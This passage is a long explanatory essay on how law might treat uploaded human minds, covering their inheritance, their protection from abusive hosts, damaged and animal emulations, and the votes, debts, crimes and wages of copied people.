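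Courts already face a similar problem when someone they have declared dead returns, and they often protect the people who relied on the declaration. In 2013 an Ohio judge refused to reverse a 1994 ruling that Donald Miller Jr., who had disappeared, was legally dead. Miller appeared in court, but state law allowed only three years to reverse the ruling. If a living man could not undo his own declaration of death after the deadline, an upload should not expect to reclaim an estate after 20 years. The approach in the middle column seems the most workable basis for a future law, since it would let the heirs keep what they inherited and let the upload own what it was given or earned.

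Under current law, Ruth can't leave her money directly to her upload. A gift to something that cannot own property fails, so the money would go to her other heirs, as it would if she had left it to her cat in the same way. Although the upload would remember her bank password, it would have no right to use the money.

It might not even have the right to use her voice. In California, if a person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, their heirs control its commercial use for 70 years. If Ruth had been a well-known singer, her children could perhaps sue the company for selling new recordings by her upload.

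### Trusts, companies and guardians

Legal scholars have written much about AI personhood but little about emulated people. Kamil Muzyka's 2013 outline of personhood law is one of the few papers that cover both AI and "emulated human entities". In a 1992 essay that may be more useful in practice, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else. One objection was that nobody could hold it responsible for mistakes, and he suggested that insurance could cover them. A court that took his approach could consider an upload's abilities before deciding whether it is a person.

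Guardianship would suit an upload poorly, even though a guardian can speak for someone who can't go to court alone. A court appoints a guardian for a person, so the law would first have to recognize the upload as one. Guardianship is also meant for people who can't make their own decisions, while a healthy upload could make decisions and would lack only the legal power to carry them out. A power of attorney wouldn't help either, because it ends when the person who granted it dies.

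A company is more promising. Ruth could set one up before her death to own the scan, rent the chips and receive whatever the upload earned. Human directors would run it, and its rules could require them to follow the upload's instructions where the law allowed. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could gain something close to legal personhood by controlling a limited liability company (LLC) whose last human member had left. Relying on such an LLC to keep an upload running would be risky, because many states dissolve an LLC that stays without members, often after 90 days.

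Officials in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, are considering a new type of company that an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay had argued in 2023 that in several states no law clearly stopped an AI from running a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission that AI probably could not start an LLC there because the process requires human involvement at several points. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had yet introduced the bill.

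The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would suit an upload poorly. The company's only owner must be a living human or a Delaware entity, so an upload could manage the business but not own it. The agent must also be a system that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", a description that does not fit Ruth well. Anyone taking part in the trial scheme must be able to "terminate" the agent when the test ends or when officials cancel it. This is a sensible precaution for ordinary software, but for an upload it could mean dismissal or deletion. The draft allows no appeal if the supervising committee cancels the test.

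A trust is probably the best option available now. Some cryonics customers use "personal revival trusts", which hold their money in case they return. Ruth could create a purpose trust, which pays for a stated aim instead of a person, and tell the trustee to keep her scan safe and her upload running. California allows such a trust for only 21 years, but Delaware permits much longer ones. She could also name someone who could take the trustee to court. She would have to choose both carefully, because the upload couldn't sue if they both neglected it.

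Money would be a bigger constraint than law. At today's prices, running an upload would cost about $350 million a year. A trust earning 4 percent a year above inflation would need nearly $9 billion to pay for that indefinitely. Storing a paused upload would cost about $34,000 a month, which a trust of about $10 million could cover. Many clients could therefore afford only storage, and a trustee who kept them paused might be doing what the trust required.

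## Protecting uploaded people from those who run them

Whoever runs an upload has more power over it than a jailer has over a prisoner. A host can pause the upload, copy it, edit it, cut it off from everyone it knows, hurt it or delete it. People outside may never find out, and the upload may not either. If a host torments someone for an hour and then restores a copy saved just beforehand, the victim has no memory of that hour and no injury as evidence of it.

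Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something in order to flourish, only the second can provide it, and the second is free to withhold it. An upload needs computing power to exist, gets it from one host and, without legal protection, depends on that host's goodwill. Small children are about as dependent, but they grow out of it. By this definition, an upload would be safer if it had more hosts to choose from, if it needed less from any one of them, or if there were limits on what a host could refuse.

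### Why a host might mistreat an upload

Some hosts might mistreat uploads out of cruelty, but money is a more likely motive. At the prices estimated earlier, pausing one upload saves about $29 million a month. Resetting one could also be profitable. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday, so it tests and resets her accordingly. Emma is a generic emulation, but a host could do the same to an upload.

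Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company has wronged Emma by the time she goes on sale. It has created her for its own purposes, destroyed many versions of her, made her suffer, and given her no say in the rules she lives under. It has also deceived, brainwashed, watched, exploited, confined and stunted her. Most of this happens in the name of safety testing.

Karnofsky warns on Cold Takes that a world of digital people could quickly become dystopian under the rule "Whoever owns the server can run whatever they want on it." People might copy themselves and then experiment on the copies, force them to work, or publish them so that anyone with a server could abuse more copies. He also notes that "digital resets" could stop a society from changing, which would make a bad government very hard to remove.

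"Lena", a short story by qntm, depicts this danger in the form of an encyclopedia article about the first scanned brain. In the story, courts have ruled that the man who was scanned cannot restrict the use of his scan, so people copy it freely. The scan starts out as a compliant worker and ends up overused and obsolete more than a century later. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, says that qntm wanted to explore dehumanization. The fictional rulings resemble *Moore*, the California decision that denied a patient property rights in his own cells.

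### What the rule of law would require

Under the rule of law, public and general rules bind everyone, and independent courts enforce them even against the powerful. That includes any technician who has power over an upload because they have the password to the system running it.

Rules help an upload only if it knows about them. A host controls everything the upload sees, so it could show the upload a forged statute, or hide the fact that it is an upload at all. Karnofsky's starting protections for digital people therefore include full information about their situation and how to contact key people. Each would also have:

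- a prepaid hosting contract lasting, for example, until 100 years after the original person's birth
- surroundings free of violence, and a bank account with some money in it
- a veto over significant changes to those surroundings
- the right to stop existing on request.

This is a good list, but parts of it would be hard to put into practice. Someone scanned at 70 would need 30 years of hosting, which would cost more than $10 billion at today's prices. A host could also abuse the right to stop existing by making an upload's life miserable until it asked to die, so the request should go to someone independent of the host. The law would also have to protect the upload's mind as well as its surroundings.

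Equal application means that the same rules bind a company, a government, a relative, or another upload that owns computers, and that uploads get the same protection as other people. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman pair this with the principle that how a being came into existence makes no difference either, so a second copy matters as much as the first. They accept that the ease of copying may justify some legal differences even between beings of equal status.

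A host could evade the substrate principle by denying that its uploads are conscious, since nobody can prove that they are. Sandberg's rule closes this gap by putting the burden of proof on the host. Under the rule, as BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly.

The second principle also applies to stolen scans. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The law should punish whoever runs a stolen scan, but the usual remedy for piracy, destroying the copies, would kill the uploaded person. A court would instead have to move the upload to a lawful host, even if the person scanned never wanted a copy to exist.

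Courts also need access to the upload. Under habeas corpus, a judge can order a jailer to produce a prisoner and justify the detention. An equivalent for uploads would require the host to connect the running upload to the court through a channel that the host doesn't control. The court would also need to check that this was the right upload and not a copy edited by the host to be more contented. A paused upload can't petition anyone, so the law should let others petition for it, as they often can for prisoners. Uploads could also check in weekly with a public registry, and a missed check-in would trigger an inquiry. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that large AI organizations appoint someone to represent digital minds, which would help, although an employee of the host can't replace a judge.

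Due process would give an upload a hearing before the host paused or altered it. In an emergency, such as a power failure, the host might have to pause the upload first and hold the hearing afterwards. The upload would not feel the pause, but its spouse would grow older and it might lose its job. Legal deadlines should therefore stop running while an upload is paused.

Copying and editing should require consent, but a host could manufacture it. Suppose each version of a sales pitch has a 3 percent chance of persuading the upload to accept an edit. If the host tried 100 versions, each on a separate copy, the chance of at least one copy agreeing would be 1 − 0.97^100, or 95 percent. The host could then delete the other 99 copies and show the court a genuine, unforced "yes". If each pitch took an hour, this would cost $4 million at today's prices, but only $3,000 if compression reduced the cost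 of running an upload to $30 an hour. Consent should therefore count only if an outside record shows how many times the host asked.

As a further safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind veto a later change after seeing its effects. An upload might live with an edit for a month, and then the host would restart the version saved before the edit and let it judge the result. This would catch edits that make people content with having been edited. However, it creates a second person during the review, and a veto might erase a month of the edited person's life, so it is best kept for serious changes to character or values.

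Bradley and Saad add that Emma can't consent to the training that shapes her values, because there is nobody able to consent until it is over. By contrast, a person who is going to be uploaded can give or refuse consent before the scan. But if the upload is a new person, the original has no right to sign away the upload's freedom. Even if the upload is the same person, a contract to become somebody's property should be void, as it is for everyone else.

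A remedy has to work against a host that would rather pay a fine than obey. The most useful remedy is probably a right to move to another host. An upload of 1.7 petabytes could cross a link of 100 gigabits per second in about 38 hours. The old host would have to delete its remaining copies, but it could never fully prove that it had, and it could hold a hidden copy hostage. The upload would also need a new host, and few companies will have 20,000 spare chips, so a public body should at least offer storage. Sandberg has proposed that uploads own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, because it is in effect their body. Ownership would stop a host from selling the machines, but whoever ran the building could still cut the power.

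### The case against early or full rights

Uploads may feel nothing, in which case giving them rights would heavily burden real people and protect nobody. Bradley and Saad reply that even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would make her treatment hard to justify. Airlines may not expose passengers to anything like that level of risk. Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in one stage of testing alone, which is still 100,000 years when discounted to 1 percent. Fitting the 10 million years into the scenario's two years would take about five million uploads running at normal speed, which requires computers far beyond today's. The argument still works with much smaller numbers, but it supports some protections better than others. A ban on tormenting uploads would barely burden an honest host, so it is worth having even at a 1 percent chance,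 while a right to run forever would be extremely expensive and needs much stronger evidence.

Safety is a better reason for limits. A resentful upload with copies of itself could do serious damage. Bradley and Saad compare destroying Emma as a precaution to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills might one day cause a catastrophe, and they add that her makers can't plead self-defence against a danger they created. Their argument is persuasive against deletion but less so against temporary confinement, since quarantine also confines people who have done nothing wrong. A court could restrict an upload's internet access while doctors and engineers examined it. It should not allow secret resets or faked surroundings, because an upload can't challenge measures it doesn't know about.

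A company might also claim that if it treats uploads well, a less scrupulous rival will overtake it. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses as an excuse. Bostrom and Shulman take the problem more seriously. They warn that the most ethical developers could lose their lead by regulating themselves, and prefer rules that many parties adopt together. A law that binds all hosts in a country would deal with domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

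The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Bradley and Saad quote, says he couldn't excuse punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. By the same reasoning, a host couldn't make up for mistreating its uploads by giving them a pleasant life. Compensation also has to reach the person who was harmed. In the example of the 100 sales pitches, a bonus for the copy that agreed does nothing for the 99 that the host deleted.

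Full equality raises a separate difficulty, because rights such as voting were designed for people who can't multiply overnight. That is a reason to adapt those particular rights, but it has no bearing on whether a host may hurt an uploaded person.

### Finding out what hosts do

Chomanski considers three tools governments could use: licences for those who create emulations, monitoring, and punishment. He doubts that they would work well, because officials are no more selfless than the people who run emulations, and companies would try to influence whoever issued the licences. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also notes that researchers lack workable ways to measure whether research ethics committees protect anyone. These findings are a reason not to trust inspectors too much, but studies of investigated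 families can't measure how much abuse the law deters in other families.

His alternative is to use competition to make protecting uploads profitable. Uploads that earned money could pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship. But an upload whose host blocks its messages can't hire anybody, and the first uploads would have to earn $40,000 an hour just to pay for their computing. One of his footnotes has a more practical version. If the upload is the same person as the original, that person can sign up with an agency before the scan, while still able to make contracts and talk to lawyers.

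Running an upload in secret would be difficult at first, because the chips for one upload can draw more power than 10,000 American homes. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use could reveal hidden laboratories. If compression allowed an upload to run on 15 chips, the hardware would fit in an office cupboard. Inspection would therefore become harder as the number of uploads grew.

A licensed host could keep a tamper-evident log of everything it did to an upload. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, and the host would send the latest code to an outside registry every hour. Changing an old entry would change all the later codes, which would no longer match the registry's. But the log wouldn't show events the host never recorded, so inspectors would have to compare it with what the chips had been doing. One upload uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, so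 running a second copy for even an hour would use 20,000 chip-hours that the log didn't account for.

| What the host does | Evidence that could reveal it | Must an inspector look inside the mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses or deletes the upload | Missed check-ins | No |
| Runs extra copies | Unexplained chip-hours | No |
| Isolates the upload | Times and addresses of blocked messages | No |
| Edits the upload | Changes in synapses that learning can't explain | Partly |
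| Torments the upload | Its sensory input, its brain activity or its own report | Usually |

The last two rows conflict with privacy. An inspector who can see whether someone is in pain may also be able to see whom they love and how they would vote, and Bradley and Saad count constant monitoring among the wrongs done to Emma. A reasonable compromise is for inspectors to routinely check only logs and chip use, and to look inside the mind only if the upload asks or the records are inconsistent.

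For those cases, Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its other memories. Its code could be public so that all sides could check it. This would protect privacy better than a human inspector, but the inspector would be a poor witness because the host couldn't cross-examine it about memories it had discarded. Its report should be enough for a search warrant but not for a conviction. The host might also show it a faked machine, so someone would have to inspect the building too.

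Encryption could keep the host from reading an upload's thoughts. In principle, a computer can run a program on data that stays encrypted, but this is usually thousands of times slower. Even a thousandfold slowdown would raise the cost of running an upload at normal speed to $40 million an hour. A cheaper option is a chip that shields its data from the machine's owner. Some AI chips already offer this, although researchers with physical access to machines have broken similar protections. Neither method can stop a host from pausing or deleting an upload. Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide, and a torturer could use the same methods to keep inspectors out.

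Thieves and hostile governments are a danger even if the host is honest. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) concludes that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can stop others from stealing processing time, but it could destabilize world politics if they can't. One reason, Bostrom and Shulman explain, is that an attacker who replaced a country's digital population could keep the computers running and take the output, whereas killing a biological population destroys the country's economy.

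Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, provided the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. It makes sense to publish the software so that outsiders can look for hidden controls, but to keep the scans private, because a leaked scan would put the person scanned at risk for as long as anyone kept a copy.

A host could also move to a country with weak laws. If hosts choose where uploads are run, countries will compete for them by offering fewer rules. Chomanski sees competition between countries as a protection, and it could be if the uploads made that choice themselves. A country could reduce the danger by banning the export of scans without the upload's consent, and by prosecuting its own citizens for abusing uploads abroad, as many countries already do for sexual offences against children. Neither measure would stop a foreign government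 from running stolen scans itself.

### Damaged uploads

The first uploads will probably be the least accurate. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch these emulations off, and he is unsure whether they could store them while trying to make a better version.

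In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma is incoherent at first, reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of processing, and becomes coherent only after about another million. An upload made from one good scan should start much closer to a working mind, but a serious modelling error could leave it confused, terrified or in pain. Its makers may not notice, because a company has more reason to prevent visible signs of suffering than to prevent the suffering itself.

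Pausing seems the best response when an upload is clearly in distress, because it stops the experience at once and keeps open the chance of repair. It is also affordable, since storing a paused upload would cost about 0.12 percent as much as running it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of the cost of running an AI system on preserving it. But an endless pause is hard to tell from death, so somebody outside the company should review each case regularly.

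Starting again from the original scan is easier than repairing a damaged upload, but the new version would remember nothing of the failed run. Sandberg calls this loss a partial death. It is minor after a minute but serious after a year, when the damaged upload may have made friends and plans. The first runs should therefore be very short. Engineers could run the upload for a few seconds, pause it to look for signs of distress, and lengthen the runs only if they found none. This test would miss errors that take a year to appear, and by then the upload should have a say in its own treatment.

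Before the scan, a person could also leave instructions about what to do if the copy wakes up badly damaged. Doctors already follow similar directives for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. If the upload is a new person, the directive has less authority, but it is probably still a better guide than the wishes of the company that made the mistake.

### Emulated animals

Emulated mice will come before emulated people, and they can't report pain or seek legal help. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is too. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. Gizmodo adds that an emulated animal might need richer surroundings if its virtual world bored it.

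Removing pain makes an upload less useful to science, because a mouse that can't feel pain is not a faithful copy of one that can. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, who might function badly without a working pain system. But many tests of fidelity don't require pain. In the memory test for flies described earlier, the upload only has to choose between two smells, so researchers don't need to repeat whatever made one of them unpleasant.

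Existing law would be a weak model. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, rats and mice, so extending it unchanged to emulations would leave out the mammal researchers are most likely to emulate first. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but also to hope for it, and he thinks liability insurers might help limit such temptations.

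If emulated animals can suffer, running a painful experiment on a thousand copies of a mouse would cause far more suffering than running it once on a living mouse, even though laboratories may present emulations as a humane replacement for live animals. Researchers should have to justify the number of runs as well as the number of animals they scan.

### Which rules must come before the first human run

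The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* holds that people must settle an emulation's moral status, and who is responsible for its wellbeing, before the technology matures. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about digital minds in general, thought it was too early to call for government regulation. They preferred research and voluntary measures, and expected no serious regulation unless AI became dramatically more capable. Since then, several US states have passed laws denying personhood to AI without waiting for the research.

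A complete code of rights can wait until there is more evidence about what uploads are like. But someone who undergoes a destructive scan can't negotiate afterwards, and the first uploads will face the greatest risk of damage. Five rules seem necessary before anyone runs one:

1. The host must register every run, and a court must be able to contact the upload directly.
2. An advocate whom the host neither chose nor pays must represent the upload from its first second.
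3. The host may not copy, edit or delete the upload without outside approval.
4. Written criteria must state when engineers have to pause it.
5. Money for long-term storage must be set aside in a trust before the scan.

These rules would cost little compared with the upload itself. At first, inspectors could visit every host, because by the estimates given earlier, all the world's AI chips together could run only about 2,000 uploads.

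## Votes, property and punishment when people can be copied

Most laws assume that each person has one body and can be in only one place at a time. Suppose Nora, an uploaded contract lawyer, lives in a country that recognizes uploads as persons. She has $1.1 million in savings, a debt of $220,000, a job at a law firm and one vote. On Monday, her host makes ten copies of her with her consent. All eleven Noras remember earning the money, taking out the loan, signing the job contract and registering to vote. On Friday, the seventh copy steals $550,000 from a client.

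If one person can branch into several, all eleven have some claim to be Nora, so a court can't use philosophy to decide who owes what. A legislature could decide that only the original is legally Nora, that all eleven share her rights and duties, or that each copy is a new person from the moment of copying. People could exploit any of these rules.

| | Only the original counts | All eleven share | Each copy is a new person |
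|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Nora gets helpers who own nothing and can't refuse bad terms | A copy who copies herself increases her side's share | Each copy can claim a new tax allowance or basic income |
| Debt | Nora can spend everything on hosting her copies, then default | One copy can borrow and leave the others to pay | Nora can give the copies her savings and keep only the debt |
| Job | The firm can use the copies without paying them | The firm can demand eleven lawyers for one salary | A copy can take the firm's secrets to a rival |
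| Vote | A government can ignore most of the people it rules | A copy can outvote the others by copying herself | A rich candidate can copy a supporter until they win |
| Crime | Copies can break the law with impunity | A copy can blackmail the others by threatening to commit a crime | A copy can steal for the others, then delete herself |

Another problem with favouring the original is that the eleven files are identical on Monday, so only a record can show which came first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company must register a subsidiary, while an AI agent can create further agents with no record of whose authority they act under. A register set up to protect uploads from their hosts should therefore also record when each copy was created, and give her her own name and a digital key for signing.

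### Savings, debts and the job

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) assumes for simplicity that the original keeps her painting, spouse and job while the copy starts with nothing. If this were the law and Nora were copied ten times, all ten copies would be destitute and running on someone else's computer.

Sharing is fairer, but the result depends on when the shares are set. If the law recalculated them by headcount, the third copy could make eleven more of herself and raise her group's share of the savings from 9 percent to 55, because the group would then be 12 of 22 Noras. It would be better to divide everything once, when the copies are made. Each Nora would get $100,000 and owe $20,000, and anyone who copied herself later would divide only her own share.

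The lender would then have eleven small debtors, some of whom might go broke. The lender should be able to recover the old debt from any of them, up to the savings that person received. New loans are riskier, because all eleven can borrow on the same credit history. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family of copies. *The Age of Em* calls such a family a clan and predicts that clans will become units of finance and liability. That would suit copies who get along, but a Nora who fell out with her clan would need a way to leave it.

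The firm hired one lawyer, so one particular Nora should keep the job and the salary. The duty to keep clients' secrets should bind everyone who remembers them. A promise not to work for rivals should bind only the Nora with the job, because otherwise the other ten couldn't practise the only profession they know. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law may have to limit copies' freedom to sell valuable intellectual property they carry in their heads, because otherwise few people would pay to train them.

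### The theft

Punishing only the seventh Nora seems the fairest starting point, since the other ten did nothing wrong on Friday, but a court first has to identify her. If the evidence shows only that one of the eleven took the money, the chance that any particular Nora did it is 9 percent, far too low to convict her. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss the same problem in *How to Count AIs* for AI agents, which can copy, merge and vanish. Penalizing the wrong AI does not deter the one that did the harm. They propose that AIs act through registered companies that humans own. Each company would hold assets, sign its actions with a unique digital certificate and pay for damage out of its own funds. Giving each Nora her own digital key would identify her without putting her under a human owner.

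It also matters when the thief decided to steal. If Nora planned the theft on Sunday, all eleven remember planning it. Conspiracy law is a reasonable model, since under it a copy who helped is guilty and one who reported the plan is not. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, suggests using a mind archived just before an event to infer what the person knew and intended. But waking Sunday's archive would create a twelfth Nora, who would need her own lawyer.

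The case is harder if a seventh copy passes the money to the others and deletes herself. Bostrom and Shulman note that threats of personal punishment don't deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, and that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds. A court could recover the $550,000 from whichever Noras held it without finding them guilty of anything, and could punish the original if she had made the copy for that purpose.

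Hanson mentions a harsher rule as viable, "though perhaps not optimal". It would hold every copy responsible for what any of them does, use fines where possible, and let families insure against those fines. A $550,000 fine, split evenly, would cost each Nora $50,000. This might make the Noras watch one another, but imprisoning all of them for one copy's crime would be indefensible. The rule would also let anyone who stole a copy ruin the whole family.

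Backups create a loophole too. Thursday's backup of the seventh copy has stolen nothing. If it could take her place, a sentence would have little effect, so a court would have to keep the thief in custody whether or not anyone ran the backup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the opposite danger, that someone could bring a digital person back against their will. It suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded.

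### What a vote would cost

If every copy has a full vote, the cost of swinging an election by making copies depends on the cost of running an upload. Suppose a candidate needs 5,000 more votes, and each copy has to run for an hour to vote. At $40,000 an hour the votes would cost $200 million, and all the world's AI chips couldn't run that many uploads at once. At $30 an hour they would cost $150,000, and at $1 an hour only $5,000. Requiring voters to have lived in the country for a year would raise the last figure to about $44 million, if time spent paused didn't count.

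In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share her voting power with them. Nora and her ten copies would each have an eleventh of a vote. If a copy who made more copies also had to split her own share with them, nobody could gain votes by copying.

The drawback is that the Noras would still have an eleventh of a vote each after 50 years of living apart and disagreeing about politics. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which applies John Rawls's political philosophy to AI, notes that Rawls's citizens are equals once they have certain moral capacities to a minimum degree. Every Nora has those capacities in full. As a compromise, each copy's fraction could grow to a full vote over 18 years, about as long as a child waits to vote. At $1 an hour per copy, running 5,000 copies for that long would cost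 nearly $800 million. A patient party might still pay, but it would risk the copies changing their political views.

Votes could also be weighted by running speed. Hanson's *The Age of Em* says that "one em one vote works badly" (an em is an upload) and that speed-weighted voting seems feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. Hanson expects an upload's cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand very slow copies could cost as much as one at normal speed. Weighting by speed would remove the advantage of running many slow voters, but it would also give more votes to people who could afford more hardware. On today's chips, many slow copies would be expensive anyway, because slowing an upload down saves little.

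*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's later proposals are too conservative and human-centred, because they adapt existing human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights may no longer apply. This objection is serious for minds that can merge or redesign themselves, but weaker for the Noras, who remain eleven recognizable people.

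### Why Hanson expects wages to fall

The Noras also compete with one another for work. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer much like Nora who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy has to start life in debt for its own hardware. The copy can reason the same way, and so can its copies, until wages fall to the lowest level that one of these lawyers will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman. This would happen even if most people refused to copy themselves, as long as a few were willing and didn't collude to keep wages up.

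Hanson described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as a sum of three costs:

wage = c + T/N + m

Here c is the cost of running the upload, T is the cost of training one for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and m is the extra cost needed to get two productive uploads to compete. Suppose training a lawyer costs $1 million and each copy works 10,000 hours. Training adds $100 to the hourly cost of a single lawyer, but only about $9 per lawyer if the cost is split among eleven copies, and ten cents if it is split among a thousand.

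Running cost matters much more. *The Age of Em* predicts that uploads will work perhaps 12 hours a day, so their pay must also cover 12 hours of rest. Temporary copies that end or retire after a task avoid most of that expense. The table assumes a thousand copies and leaves out m.

| Running cost per hour | Lowest wage, working 12 hours a day | Lowest wage, temporary copy | Whom uploads could undercut |
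|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | Nobody |
| $200 | $400 | $200 | Only the most expensive professionals |
| $30 | $60 | $30 | A lawyer who charges $200 |
| $1 | $2.10 | $1.10 | Also a call-centre worker on $20 |

In the middle rows, the result depends on the omitted m. *The Age of Em* predicts that almost all wages will settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once competing uploads from a thousand scanned people are available. At a running cost of $30 an hour, an upload working 12 hours a day could then earn as much as $240 an hour, and the human lawyer would keep her clients. The margin also matters to uploads. Bayesian Investor asks whether Hanson means 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. An upload could save enough for a year without work in two years at 50 percent, but would need a century at 1 percent.

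The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, so Hanson can't predict how uploads would live from how ordinary people behave. This is a good objection to the social detail in Hanson's book, but copying such workers would make low wages more likely. In a 1994 article, Hanson himself expected lenders to seek out capable people with extreme and pliable values. Bostrom and Shulman treat this kind of selection as a reason to distrust consent, because one unusually compliant person could create an enormous exploited underclass by copying herself.

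A better reply is that Hanson may have the order wrong, and AGI may come before uploads. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrive. If AGI comes first, it could push wages down before any upload competes for work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if the supply of labour grows much faster than railways and other capital that is slow to build, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. An upload that needs 20,000 chips couldn't undercut an AI model that needs about a dozen. Wages might not fall straight away, though. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an early period in which machines raise human wages by making workers more productive, before they start to replace them.

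Hanson expects total wealth to rise despite low wages, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. People with only their labour to sell would need compensation to do the same. Hanson would tax copies rather than ban them and give the proceeds to those who lost out. He concedes in a footnote that, if wealth is measured per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

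### Limits on copying

A copied adult can start work at once, whereas a human child takes nine months of pregnancy and years of care. If factories could supply the hardware, a million uploads doubling every month would become more than 900 million within ten months. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such growth would make a universal basic income unsustainable. Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million people $12,000 a year. If 900 million uploads join on equal terms, the payment falls to $1,200. An upload that costs ten cents an hour to run could live on that, but a biological person could not. The uploads would also have enough votes to rewrite the rules on welfare and property.

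*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper confuses the claims of individuals with those of groups. The objection is right that no single Nora deserves more than a biological person merely because there are many of her, but the budget still has to cover everyone.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone creating a new mind could be required to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or to obtain a permit under a quota. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky extends his prepaid hosting contract to every copy and adds that copies owe their creators nothing. That condition would do a lot to keep wages up, because a copy with no debt and decades of paid hosting can turn down bad jobs. In Hanson's account, a copy may instead start out owing the price of its own hardware.

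How much a bond limits copying depends on running costs. Thirty years of hosting at $1 an hour costs about $263,000, so Nora's savings would cover four copies. At ten cents an hour they would cover 41, and a political party could fund 5,000 copies as voters for about $131 million. A bond would therefore protect copies from destitution much better than it would protect elections, which need their own rule.

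Quotas could stop the growth directly, but whoever set them would decide how many future voters there were. Hosts could also make copies in secret or abroad. *The Age of Em* accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but says this would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### The objection from reproductive freedom

Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on how fast uploads can reproduce need not be discriminatory, though they acknowledge that similar limits on humans would infringe reproductive liberty. Their test is whether we would accept the same rule for biological people who had the same abilities. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, some would create far more children than they could support, and societies would probably restrict how fast people could do it.

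The reply justifies limits on mass copying better than it justifies a total ban. One extra Nora burdens the public no more than one baby does, and probably less, since she can work. A law that followed the analogy would let everyone make a few endowed copies over a lifetime and apply its strictest rules only to people who wanted thousands. It would also have to cover companies and governments, which have more reason than most individuals to mass-produce people.

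### Ten years at a thousand times normal speed

If the court sentences the seventh Nora to ten calendar years and she runs at five times normal speed, the sentence will feel like 50 years. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the benefit of a longer life should be measured in experienced time rather than clock time. The same reasoning should apply to what a prisoner loses. The table also shows a 30-day notice period. Today's chips might allow speeds of up to five times normal, and a thousand times normal is the typical working speed in *The Age of Em*.

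| Running speed | Ten calendar years feel like | Ten experienced years take | 30 calendar days feel like | 30 experienced days take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of normal | 3.7 days | 10,000 years | 43 minutes | 82 years |
| Normal | 10 years | 10 years | 30 days | 30 days |
| 5 times normal | 50 years | 2 years | 150 days | 6 days |
| 1,000 times normal | 10,000 years | 3.7 days | 82 years | 43 minutes |

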